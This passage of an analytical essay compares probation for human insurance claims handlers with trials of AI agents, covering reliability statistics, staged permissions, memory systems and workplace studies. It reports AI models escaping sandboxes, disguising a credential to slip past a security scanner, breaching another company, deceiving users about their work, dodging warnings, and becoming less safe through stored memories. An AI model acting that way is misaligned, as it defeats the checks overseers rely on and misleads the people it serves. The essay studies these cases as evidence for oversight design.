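*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real prior knowledge in such cases, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can disagree. After 200 clean claims, an assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a future rate of about 0.50%, while one who began with the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, would expect 0.25%. The paper also warns that a cautious upper bound can mislead later decisions. If the insurer compared the agent's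 upper bound of 1.5% with a human average of 1%, it might reject an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

The rule's assumptions often fail in a claims office. One is that tasks are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. If the 200 claims came from 40 apartment blocks, with five flats in each damaged by the same leak, the insurer may in effect have only 40 tests, which would raise the bound to 7.5%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI agents in digital workspaces, allows for this in its margins of error. Its test cases come from 76 source tasks, and it samples all the cases from one source task together instead of treating them as unrelated.

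Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best" for self-driving software, whose successive decisions may be connected. Doubts about independence can limit the confidence that any amount of testing gives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example based on nuclear reactor protection systems. If the software might be free of faults, each further clean test raises an assessor's confidence, but only towards a ceiling below 100%. If that possibility is ruled out, a long enough run of clean tests can reduce confidence, perhaps because it suggests that the tests are repeating one another.

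Tasks are representative if they resemble the ones the candidate will face later. A plumber's trial in July, for example, includes few frozen pipes. Some evidence carries over between settings, but less than one might hope. In a worked example about self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, which support 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The new setting was also easier, with difficult scenarios making up 9% of the total, compared with 14% in the old setting.

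"No failures" has to mean that none occurred, including ones nobody noticed. When the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer who then gives up, the failure goes unrecorded. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar problem with a safety monitor that brakes a vehicle. A safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also find that logs which record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The insurer should count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments.

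### Extending trust gradually

The rule of three requires a great deal of testing when failures must be rare. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) cite a calculation that a self-driving vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. They propose a more modest goal than proving a failure rate for the vehicle's whole life. Its operator works out how much further it can go before the risk of a mishap becomes too high, a distance they call the confidence horizon.

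Their method starts from how confident the operator is, before the trial, that the system has no dangerous faults. If the operator is 90% confident, a period of operation without mishaps supports about 94% confidence that the next five periods of the same length will also be free of them. For the insurer, 200 clean claims would support about 94% confidence that the next 1,000 will also be clean.

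For the other 10%, the method conservatively assumes the most damaging failure rate, which here is roughly one mistake in 550 claims. An agent with that rate has a 70% chance of passing the trial but only a 16% chance of getting through the next 1,000 claims without a mistake. This rate is the most damaging because a much worse agent would probably have failed the trial and a much better one would do less harm later.

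However, few insurers could justify a 90% belief that an agent built on a language model has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief may be plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for the controls of self-driving vehicles, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning. They suggest that developers of complex systems might instead show that the failure rate is probably below some tiny bound. If the insurer initially had only a 52% belief that the agent was faultless, it could be 90% confident about the next 100 claims, half the number in its trial. To be 90% confident about the next 20,000, it would have to be almost that confident before the trial started.

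The horizon also runs out sooner as use grows. If one copy of the agent took three months to handle 200 claims and the insurer now sets up ten copies, they will use up a horizon of 1,000 claims in six weeks. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about a manufacturer that adds vehicles to its fleet at a steady rate. After a year without mishaps, a horizon that would last five years for a fleet of constant size lasts only about a year and a half. Further operation without mishaps extends the horizon, but one mishap destroys the confidence altogether, because the argument depended on there being no faults.

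This gives the insurer a sensible reason to start small, but no earlier record supports the first 200 claims. Its confidence in them has to come from laboratory tests, spending limits or the supervisor's review. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. The insurer would need a separate argument to draw conclusions about a changed version.

### The advantage of fixed weights

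A static model satisfies part of that last condition better than any employee can. If the provider doesn't change the weights and the insurer doesn't change the instructions or tools, every claim in the record is evidence about the system that will handle the next one, but the handler's early decisions are out of date after three months of corrections. The insurer can also take an old claim whose correct outcome it knows, give it to a static model without memory, and then give the model the same claim with one detail changed, whereas the handler would remember the first version.

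Evidence accumulates much faster when the agent is copied. If fifty copies each handle 200 claims in three months, that makes 10,000 claims. If none contains a mistake, and the claims are independent and representative, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%. At 200 claims every three months, the handler would need twelve and a half years to handle that many. Fifty handlers could do it in three months, but their combined record would describe the average handler, and one terrible handler might go unnoticed.

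The copies also share every fault, so 50 of them given the same misleading photograph provide hardly more evidence than one copy. Extra copies help the insurer only if they process different claims.

An improving record is also suspicious when an agent's weights are fixed. Suppose an agent made 12 mistakes in its first 100 claims and none in the next 200, an overall mistake rate of 4%. An agent with a constant 4% rate would get through 200 claims without a mistake about once in 3,500 attempts. The insurer should therefore look for another cause, such as a supervisor who has stopped checking carefully, before concluding that the agent has learned the job.

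### Easy to demote, hard to promote

Weber and Taneja's staged design uses this kind of evidence to set an agent's permissions. Even when the correction rate supports a promotion, a person must authorize it. Demotion is automatic, and either a rising correction rate or unfamiliar work can trigger it. To regain its permissions, the agent must meet the promotion criteria again and get a new authorization. This asymmetry makes sense if an undeserved demotion takes up a few hours of the supervisor's time and an undeserved promotion costs the insurer a large payment.

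Moving between these tiers changes only what the agent may do. The wider design can eventually retrain the model on people's corrections, but the insurer could adopt the tiers without the retraining or the correction memory.

Used as a filter, the promotion rule gives an agent many chances to pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 5%, each window contains 100 claims, and the agent's true correction rate is 8%. The agent has about an 18% chance of meeting the threshold in any one window, and a 63% chance of meeting it at least once in five windows. The requirement to improve on an earlier window will block some of these promotions, and a careful person may refuse others. An insurer could also limit the number of attempts or use longer windows.

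Automatic demotion should catch some of the agents that slip through, but promotion weakens the measurement that demotion relies on. At the highest tier, people step in only for exceptions, so they see and correct fewer mistakes. If a supervisor reads every claim and catches every mistake, an agent that errs on 6% of claims has a correction rate of 6%. If she reads only a tenth of the claims and the system still divides by the total, the rate appears to be 0.6%, too low to trigger demotion at a 5% limit. Weber and Taneja keep other checks running at this tier, including automatic quality scores. The insurer could also calculate the rate using only the claims the supervisor reads, and choose those at random after the agent has decided them, so that the agent can't tell which claims will be checked.

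## What is lost when probation can only filter?

Ten weeks into the trial, the supervisor notices that both the handler and the agent pay leak claims too readily when the photographs are blurred. The insurer can stop either from settling such claims alone. It can also explain the problem to the handler, who may still be treating blurred photographs correctly years later, but a trial that only filters cannot give the agent a lasting correction like this.

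The most obvious loss is the chance to repair the fault. While teaching the handler, the insurer also passes on unwritten customs, sees how she responds to correction and adjusts the job to suit her.

### Repairing a fault

To put a rough price on repair, let the figures below stand for thousands of dollars to the insurer over the next year.

| What the insurer does about the fault | Value |
|---|---|
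| Keeps the handler on as she is | 40 |
| Restricts her to claims without photographs | 60 |
| Replaces her | 50 |
| Tries to correct her, and replaces her if that fails | 75 |

The last figure assumes that correction costs 10 in the supervisor's time and has a 70% chance of working. A corrected handler is worth 100, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 75. Without correction, the insurer's best choice is to restrict her, which is worth 60. It therefore loses 15 when it can only filter. (It would lose 18 if it could still give her the restricted job after a failed correction, but assume that someone else has that job by then.)

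Let *p* be the chance that correction works, *c* its cost and *r* the value of restricting her, provided that restriction remains the best alternative. The value of being able to correct her is

max(0, 50 + 50*p* − *c* − *r*)

If the other figures stay the same, this value falls to zero when *p* drops to 40%, *c* rises to 25 or *r* rises to 75. Beyond those points, the insurer wouldn't attempt correction even if it could. *p* is probably well below 40% for a handler who has been paying her cousin's invented claims, so a trial that can only catch and reject her does as well as one that can also teach. The insurer also loses almost nothing by only filtering if blurred photographs turn up twice a year. It loses most when a candidate makes an honest mistake that affects much of the work and that one conversation would probably fix.

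### Fifty copies with the same fault

If the insurer dismisses one of its fifty handlers, it loses 2% of its capacity, and her colleagues can cover her claims. But rejecting the model version behind fifty copies of an agent removes all fifty at once, including their good work on other claims. Blocking blurred photographs in every copy is much less disruptive, so the insurer will be tempted to restrict a model when it would have dismissed an employee.

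That disruption matters, but the number of copies isn't in itself a reason for leniency. Every copy has the fault, so the harm grows with the number of copies as fast as the good work does. Multiplying 40, 60 and 50 by fifty leaves them in the same order.

Correction, however, becomes much more valuable. If a single fix costing 10 could repair every copy, it would be worth 50 × 85 − 10 = 4,240, compared with 3,000 for restriction. If the insurer couldn't make that fix, it would lose 1,240, or almost 25 per copy instead of 15. Even a fix costing 1,000 would be worthwhile. If the fix failed, though, it would fail in all fifty copies at once.

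OpenAI's treatment of two of its models is consistent with the pressure to keep a widely used model. Both were involved when models under test escaped their isolated environment in the summer of 2026 and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated one, an unreleased model that it has not named, according to Fortune (2026). The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still in use in September, when *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a newer model, compared that model's speed with Sol's. Deactivating the unreleased model presumably inconvenienced far fewer people than deactivating Sol would have. However, the two models may also have played different parts in the attack.

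OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

Unlike the insurer, a developer can retrain the model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had done this with the long-running model whose internal use it paused and then restored. One of the model's failures came during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox that blocked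 outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

On another task, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential.

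Before restoring access, OpenAI changed both the model and its surroundings. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. Suspending access was also a temporary change to the model's permissions.

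OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

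That record is reassuring about the model and its monitor together, but it is much weaker evidence about the model alone. The replay tested whether the safeguards caught bad actions and did not establish whether the model had stopped attempting them, so OpenAI could not rely on the same record if it later removed the monitor.

The company made a different decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing on September 28 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively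 than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

This decision changed only the model's permissions, as the public never got access. The model may still be released, since Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI was working on safety and alignment before releasing it or later models.

In the meantime, customers got a replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was an upgrade of a cheaper model. Its faults had to be found too, just as an employer that replaces a disappointing recruit has to find out what is wrong with the next one. Its failure rate on a safety stress test for computer use was 4.3%, compared with 17.4% for the previous version, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. It still tried to get round warnings 23.5% of the time, down from 64.4%.

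Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Supervisors face a similar problem, because a handler scolded for one careless payment may start refusing honest customers. But a supervisor can tell her the next day that she has gone too far, whereas a developer has to retrain and retest the model.

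### Customs that nobody wrote down

The agent will go on refusing elderly customers by letter, because nobody wrote down the custom the handler learned over lunch. A trial can catch this only if somebody thinks to check for it, and people often notice a custom only when a newcomer breaks it.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes many such moments at a large technology company. Over five months, an AI agent called Team Agent worked in the group chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. It could act without being asked, and it produced over 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams.

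Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It cited old, speculative notes as if they had settled the matter. When two versions of a document differed, it left comments reporting an error, and one morning these false alarms took many developers away from their work. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent shared a link to the unfinished draft. It had access to the file, but a tactful colleague would have asked before sharing it.

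The agent did better with customs it could infer from the volume of messages. In a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that two people dominating the conversation move to a side thread, and a participant thought it had handled this well. But it could not reliably tell a lively debate from a quarrel, so it interrupted colleagues who were happily exchanging ideas and offered to schedule a meeting.

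A lack of memory cannot fully explain these failures, because each team's copy of Team Agent had a memory, as well as instructions that the team could customize. The developers had also deliberately made the agent very proactive, and a more reserved one might have caused less trouble. The researchers sought out people with both positive and negative views of the agent, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the failures were. But the failures do illustrate why an insurer would struggle to write a complete test of its customs in advance, since few companies would think to write a rule against tagging the vice president in 16 bugs before it had happened.

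### How a candidate takes correction

When the supervisor reverses a decision, the handler may ask why, produce a plumber's report that proves her right, sulk, or agree and then repeat the mistake later. Her reaction is evidence about how she will behave once nobody reviews her work. Suppose that after a correction, conscientious handlers repeat the mistake on 5% of similar claims and careless ones on 40%. If the supervisor initially thinks the handler is equally likely to be either, three similar claims without a repeat raise the chance that she is conscientious to 80%.

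The supervisor cannot apply this reasoning to a static agent without memory, because a repeated mistake may mean only that a new session has started.

Agents also tend to respond politely to correction, which makes them easy to misread. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues described asking Team Agent to respond less often. It replied "Sure", but the participant didn't know where in its memory the change had gone. On another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a public channel to stop talking. It replied by private message that it would have preferred to be told privately. The lead was impressed, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. From a new employee, that message would suggest some courage and a sense of how colleagues should treat each other. But Team Agent's developers had instructed it to adopt a friendly, social persona, so the message is little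 evidence of how it would behave when the stakes were higher.

Some of the evidence is still available within a single session. A tester can refuse a request, block an action or display a warning and see what the model does next. When OpenAI's long-running model was blocked, it disguised its credential, which reveals at least as much as a handler's sulking would. The tests of whether GPT-6.1 Sol tries to get round warnings measure a similar tendency. But probation that only filters can't show whether a lesson lasts. If the handler is told about blurred photographs in May and queries an illegible receipt in July without a reminder, the supervisor learns that she understood the point and remembered it.

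### Adjusting the job from both sides

The handler was a nurse before she joined the insurer, and by her second month the supervisor notices that she reads medical reports better than anyone else in the office. She would like more injury claims, and the supervisor would like to pay fewer outside doctors, so they rearrange her job. A test of her performance in the original job would not have revealed this opportunity.

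Teams also rearranged Team Agent's job, but the staff had to do most of the negotiating among themselves. They disagreed about its place in the team. One participant compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. One manager thought it could help by pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour in chat when no colleague dared to, while others thought only people should give such feedback.

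Several participants believed the agent should earn its independence. One team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chats, where colleagues could easily correct mistakes. Another participant described the same approach with junior employees, who get easy tasks first and more freedom if they do well.

This works for people because someone who does easy tasks well can usually cope with slightly harder ones. It worked less well with Team Agent. One participant observed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, which is unusual in people. Their example was agents that are great at debugging but get all the social norms wrong. A clean record on easy tasks may therefore justify less trust in an agent than it would in a junior colleague.

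The developers made adjustments too. To protect privacy, they kept one-to-one conversations with the agent out of its context for group chats. This frustrated a participant who wanted to brief the agent privately before a group discussion, the way one might brief a project manager.

Staff changed their habits to suit the agent. Some moved sensitive discussions about hiring to chats it could not read, and one suspected that the whole team was using its chat less. Another said that when they asked for help, the agent only added a reaction, and colleagues then stayed silent because they assumed someone was dealing with it. These are impressions, as the researchers did not measure chat use. But an insurer that judged its agent only by its claims decisions would overlook this kind of problem.

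People who felt that management had imposed Team Agent on them were less tolerant of its mistakes. A team that had chosen to use the same agent might therefore have given it a better record.

### Does training before release replace socialization?

A developer might reply that its models are already socialized when they reach the insurer, because it can write down how it wants a model to behave and train the model to comply. OpenAI has published such a document, the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi found the Spec's level of detail extremely helpful but criticized its long-term implications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "Alignment Values Training" and on avoiding misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing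 misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's training works. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

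These are OpenAI's own tests, and a company that builds a test around a known incident has probably also worked hard to prevent a repeat. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The attacks were simulated, but the two results together suggest that a model can stay within its limits in one kind of situation and exceed them in another. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet OpenAI's standard a few weeks later, which suggests that good conduct in one version does not guarantee it in the next.

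The developer's reply is still partly right. Training before release can teach a model what almost every employer wants, such as reporting completed work honestly and respecting the limits of an assignment. It shapes every copy at once, without taking up the time of the insurer's supervisor. Few supervisors could make a dishonest adult honest in three months. In this respect, the training resembles professional education, which gives accountants and nurses standards they take from one employer to the next.

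But accountants and nurses still have to learn how their new workplace works. If the developer has never heard of this insurer's custom of phoning elderly customers, it cannot train the agent to follow it. A longer list of principles would not help when workplaces want opposite things. One participant trusted Team Agent more because of its sociable manner, while another disliked its emojis and jokes and wanted an impersonal tool, so any single default would have displeased one of them. Some norms also arise after training. For example, the insurer might decide after a flood to send every claim from one village to a special team.

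A developer could instead train the general habit of finding out local customs. An agent that asked before sharing a draft or tagging an executive would have avoided two of Team Agent's blunders, and a good new employee does much the same in her first week. But her colleagues put up with her questions because they expect her to remember the answers.

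## Can instructions and memory replace learning on the job?

An agent with an external memory can keep the answers to its questions, even though its weights don't change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article, compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

### How a correction reaches the next claim

The supervisor might phrase her correction on the slow leak as "gradual damage, excluded". *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory system that could turn those words into a lasting rule. After the case ends, the software shows the model the whole exchange, including the correction, and prompts it to write one rule that states a situation and what to do in it. The model also writes a question it might ask in a later session when it needs the rule. The software rejects malicious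 or worthless entries, merges near-duplicates and stores the rest. When the next leak claim arrives, the model searches the store, the software copies any matching rules into the context, and the model then decides the claim.

The correction can fail at any of these steps. The model might write "refuse leak claims", which is too broad, or "refuse claims for kitchen floors", which picks out the wrong detail. The software might merge the rule with a similar one and make it less precise. The next customer might complain of swollen skirting boards without mentioning a leak, so the search finds nothing, or the model might not search at all. It might also find the rule but wrongly apply it to a burst pipe. If writing, storage, retrieval and application each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the correction will change the next relevant decision only 66% of the time.

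The insurer could avoid the search by adding the rule to the standing instructions at the start of every session, but these take up room in the context. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests keeping only short notes there and leaving the details in documents the model can look up. In its example, a model can read a million tokens (fragments of text) at once and needs half of that for its work. If it adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it runs out of room after 50 days. The essay calls this close to a worst case, since most notes could be much shorter.

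### Can written notes teach a job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that instructions and memory can't replace learning on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't get better. He could keep adjusting the instructions, but the models improved far less than his human editors, who noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked.

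Patel compares improving a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student only notes to play from. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes became. Patel did find that a model could improve within a session. It began to suggest good paragraphs after he rewrote several of its earlier ones, but it lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. His coding assistant would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

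Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that simple extra training would probably fix Patel's podcasting problem, but that nobody had yet made such training easy for customers. A company could specialize a model further by training it for insurance, then for one insurer, then for that insurer's claims office, leaving only the remaining details to written notes. Greenblatt also thought models fail at most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. In software engineering, for example, he thought they were often just confused.

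*When Memories Get Good* blames the poor results so far on bad note-taking rather than on the notes themselves. People have to store what they learn in long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, whereas a model can hold several novels' worth of text. To write a useful note, a model has to work out which of the things it knows came from this job, then guess how a fresh session will read the note. Models also misuse the notes they have. In the essay's example, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about apples in conversations where it was irrelevant. The essay proposes, but does not test, training models on note-taking by scoring how well later sessions perform with the notes.

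The saxophone comparison works well for skills that experts can't put into words. A handler who senses that a customer's story is slightly off may be unable to explain why to a colleague or record the reason in a database. But the leak exclusion can be written in one sentence. The comparison also assumes a beginner, and a model trained on a vast amount of text about insurance is more like an experienced saxophonist who only needs to know which key the band is playing in. Patel was describing the models of mid-2025, and *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer ones use their memories better. How much better has to be measured, and it probably differs from job to job.

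### An experiment with 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested written memory on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talked to a customer played by another model, searched about 700 policy documents and changed records in a database. It succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state.

The agent went through the whole set of tasks four times, attempting each task once per pass. One version had no memory between attempts. A second was told only whether each attempt had succeeded and had to work out its own lessons. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. All three could search the policy documents, so any advantage came from the memory.

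| Model | Feedback stored in memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Verdicts alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the model also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 started from a much higher level and still gained about 15 percentage points, so the benefit of memory is not limited to weak models.

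The improvement came between rounds. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Sonnet still failed half the tasks on its fourth attempt, although the software had supplied the correct actions after every earlier failure. An insurer would worry about a handler who needed that much repetition, even though the tasks are hard. The best published models solve only about 40% of them, even when given the necessary documents in advance.

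The gains were also unreliable. After Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With verdicts alone, the figure was 88%, perhaps because the model was mostly repeating solutions it had found on its own. So a supervisor who sees the agent handle a leak claim correctly in May can't be sure that it has retained the lesson.

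Since the tasks recurred, the memory may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the stored rules describe situations, and that the simulated customer's words change each time. They also gave each model the other's notes, and both improved. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Sonnet's notes, more often than with its own. This result is useful for an insurer that wants to keep its notes when it changes models, but it doesn't settle the objection, because stored answers would also help any model that read them.

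The first round is more revealing because its tasks were new to the agent. By the last tasks in that round, the agent's memory held lessons from dozens of others, yet both models did about as well in the round as they did without memory. The lessons helped with repeated tasks but seem to have done little for new ones. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. Remembering old cases would still help a lot in a claims office that handles leaks every week, but it gives less reason to expect good judgment on the first claim for damage by a neighbour's drone.

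The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once. Their feedback was always correct, but a real supervisor sometimes reverses a good decision, and the agent would then store a false rule that looks just like the true ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such entries, warns that retrieval can repeatedly bring back a wrong instruction in otherwise harmless tasks.

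### The same onboarding can produce different agents

An insurer might hope to write down a good onboarding procedure and use it to set up an equally good agent in every branch. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) tried to automate such a procedure. In their system, one AI agent trains another to fill in forms asking health insurers to approve genetic sequencing. The second agent should submit valid requests and stop when a patient's record contains a serious error. The trainer gets 20 practice cases and 12 rounds to change the second agent's instructions, underlying model or harness (the software that connects the model to its tools).

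Arora and Liu ran the procedure three times with identical practice cases, then tested each agent on 180 new ones. The agents scored 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1, and submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid forms. When the researchers tested one finished agent three times, its score varied by less than 0.02, so nearly all of the difference between agents came from the onboarding.

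Part of that difference arose because the trainer was free to change models, and failed attempts to do so used up early rounds in the two weaker runs. An insurer that kept the same model and changed only the instructions and memory might get more consistent results, and three runs are too few to estimate how much results usually vary. Still, a good record applies only to the agent that earned it, so if the insurer repeats the procedure in another branch, the new agent needs its own trial.

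### What notes lose over time

When a long session fills the context, the software often replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Zahn and Chana (2026) measured the resulting information loss in *Facts as First Class Objects*. Before compaction, the models they tested retrieved facts perfectly even when the context was 97.5% full. Compaction destroyed 60% of the facts and 54% of the project's constraints, the rules the work had to follow. The loss was similar across four leading models.

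When a constraint vanished, no error message appeared and the model went back to a reasonable default, which makes the loss hard to notice. If a summary drops the custom of phoning elderly customers, the agent will send them a polite letter, as most insurers do. A supervisor who checks the letter will find nothing wrong unless she remembers the custom. Zahn and Chana recommend storing each fact as a separate entry that the software never has to summarize, but the agent still has to find the right entry in each new session.

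Notes can also gradually change in meaning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing makes stored knowledge less accurate. For example, "phone customers over 75 before a refusal" might become "older customers prefer the phone" and then "avoid sending letters". The paper also describes how procedures decline when an agent stores a clumsy workaround that once worked and keeps using it after a better method is available. People also hold on to old workarounds.

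### Fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Even with every note intact, the agent may follow its rules in one setting and break them in another. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 210 workplace tasks and kept the tasks the same while varying the supervisor's messages, the messages from other agents acting as colleagues, and the agent's stored memories. Other AI models, checked against human judgments, decided whether the agent had leaked information, done something destructive or delivered poor work.

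In a neutral office, the models did at least one of these things in 26.7% of runs. The rate rose by 42.7 percentage points when a hostile supervisor replaced a supportive one, by 39.8 points when reckless colleagues replaced careful ones, and by 33.5 points when resentful or careless memories replaced cautious ones. For each kind of misbehaviour taken separately, the increases ranged from 21 to 48 points.

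The hostile supervisor used a harsh tone and also asked the agent to skip checks, release restricted material or carry out risky operations, so the experiment combines social pressure with improper orders. The effect varied greatly between models. Replacing a neutral supervisor with a hostile one raised the rate from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for HY-3. Luo and colleagues cite related work from 2026, including PACT, which varies pressure from users and supervisors, and ManagerBench, which tests how models trade safety against practical goals in management.

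Unauthorized disclosure rose from 16.5% with no bad influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three, so the effects didn't simply add up. When the researchers gave an agent with bad memories a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, its rate of misbehaviour rose by another 14.5 points, with increases in all six models. Luo and colleagues point out that theories of human misconduct, which rely on resentment and a sense of injustice, can't explain this.

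These results complicate the usual advice to put a patient, experienced person in charge of the trial. A patient supervisor will teach the handler more and write better corrections for the agent, but the trial will then show only how the agent behaves under a patient supervisor. Before trusting the agent more widely, the insurer should also test it with a manager who demands that it clear the backlog by five o'clock.

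### When experience makes an agent less careful

An agent's memory can make the agent behave less safely even when nobody is pressuring it to. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and store the strategies it found useful. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

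In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models a short history of past cases and customer ratings, then a new case where the approach that had earned good ratings would be wrong. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others chose the well-rated approach in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent, whose past patients had liked reassurance, told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the percentages show that models can be misled this way, but not how often an ordinary history would mislead the insurer's agent.

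They also followed one customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it after every ten. Its behaviour stayed stable until the test at round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An insurer whose trial ended at round 50 would have had a good record and no warning. (A handler might draw the same conclusion from one grateful customer, but she is likely to hear about it from the accounts department.)

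Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its original rate.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ordinary work is enough to cause such problems. Counting violations over time can be misleading. When they ran an agent on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company got into trouble. So the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at regular intervals and tested the agent with each copy on the same requests, without letting it store anything new. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

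Violations generally increased as the memory grew. In simulated medical and university office work, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate the risk in normal use because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly selected requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

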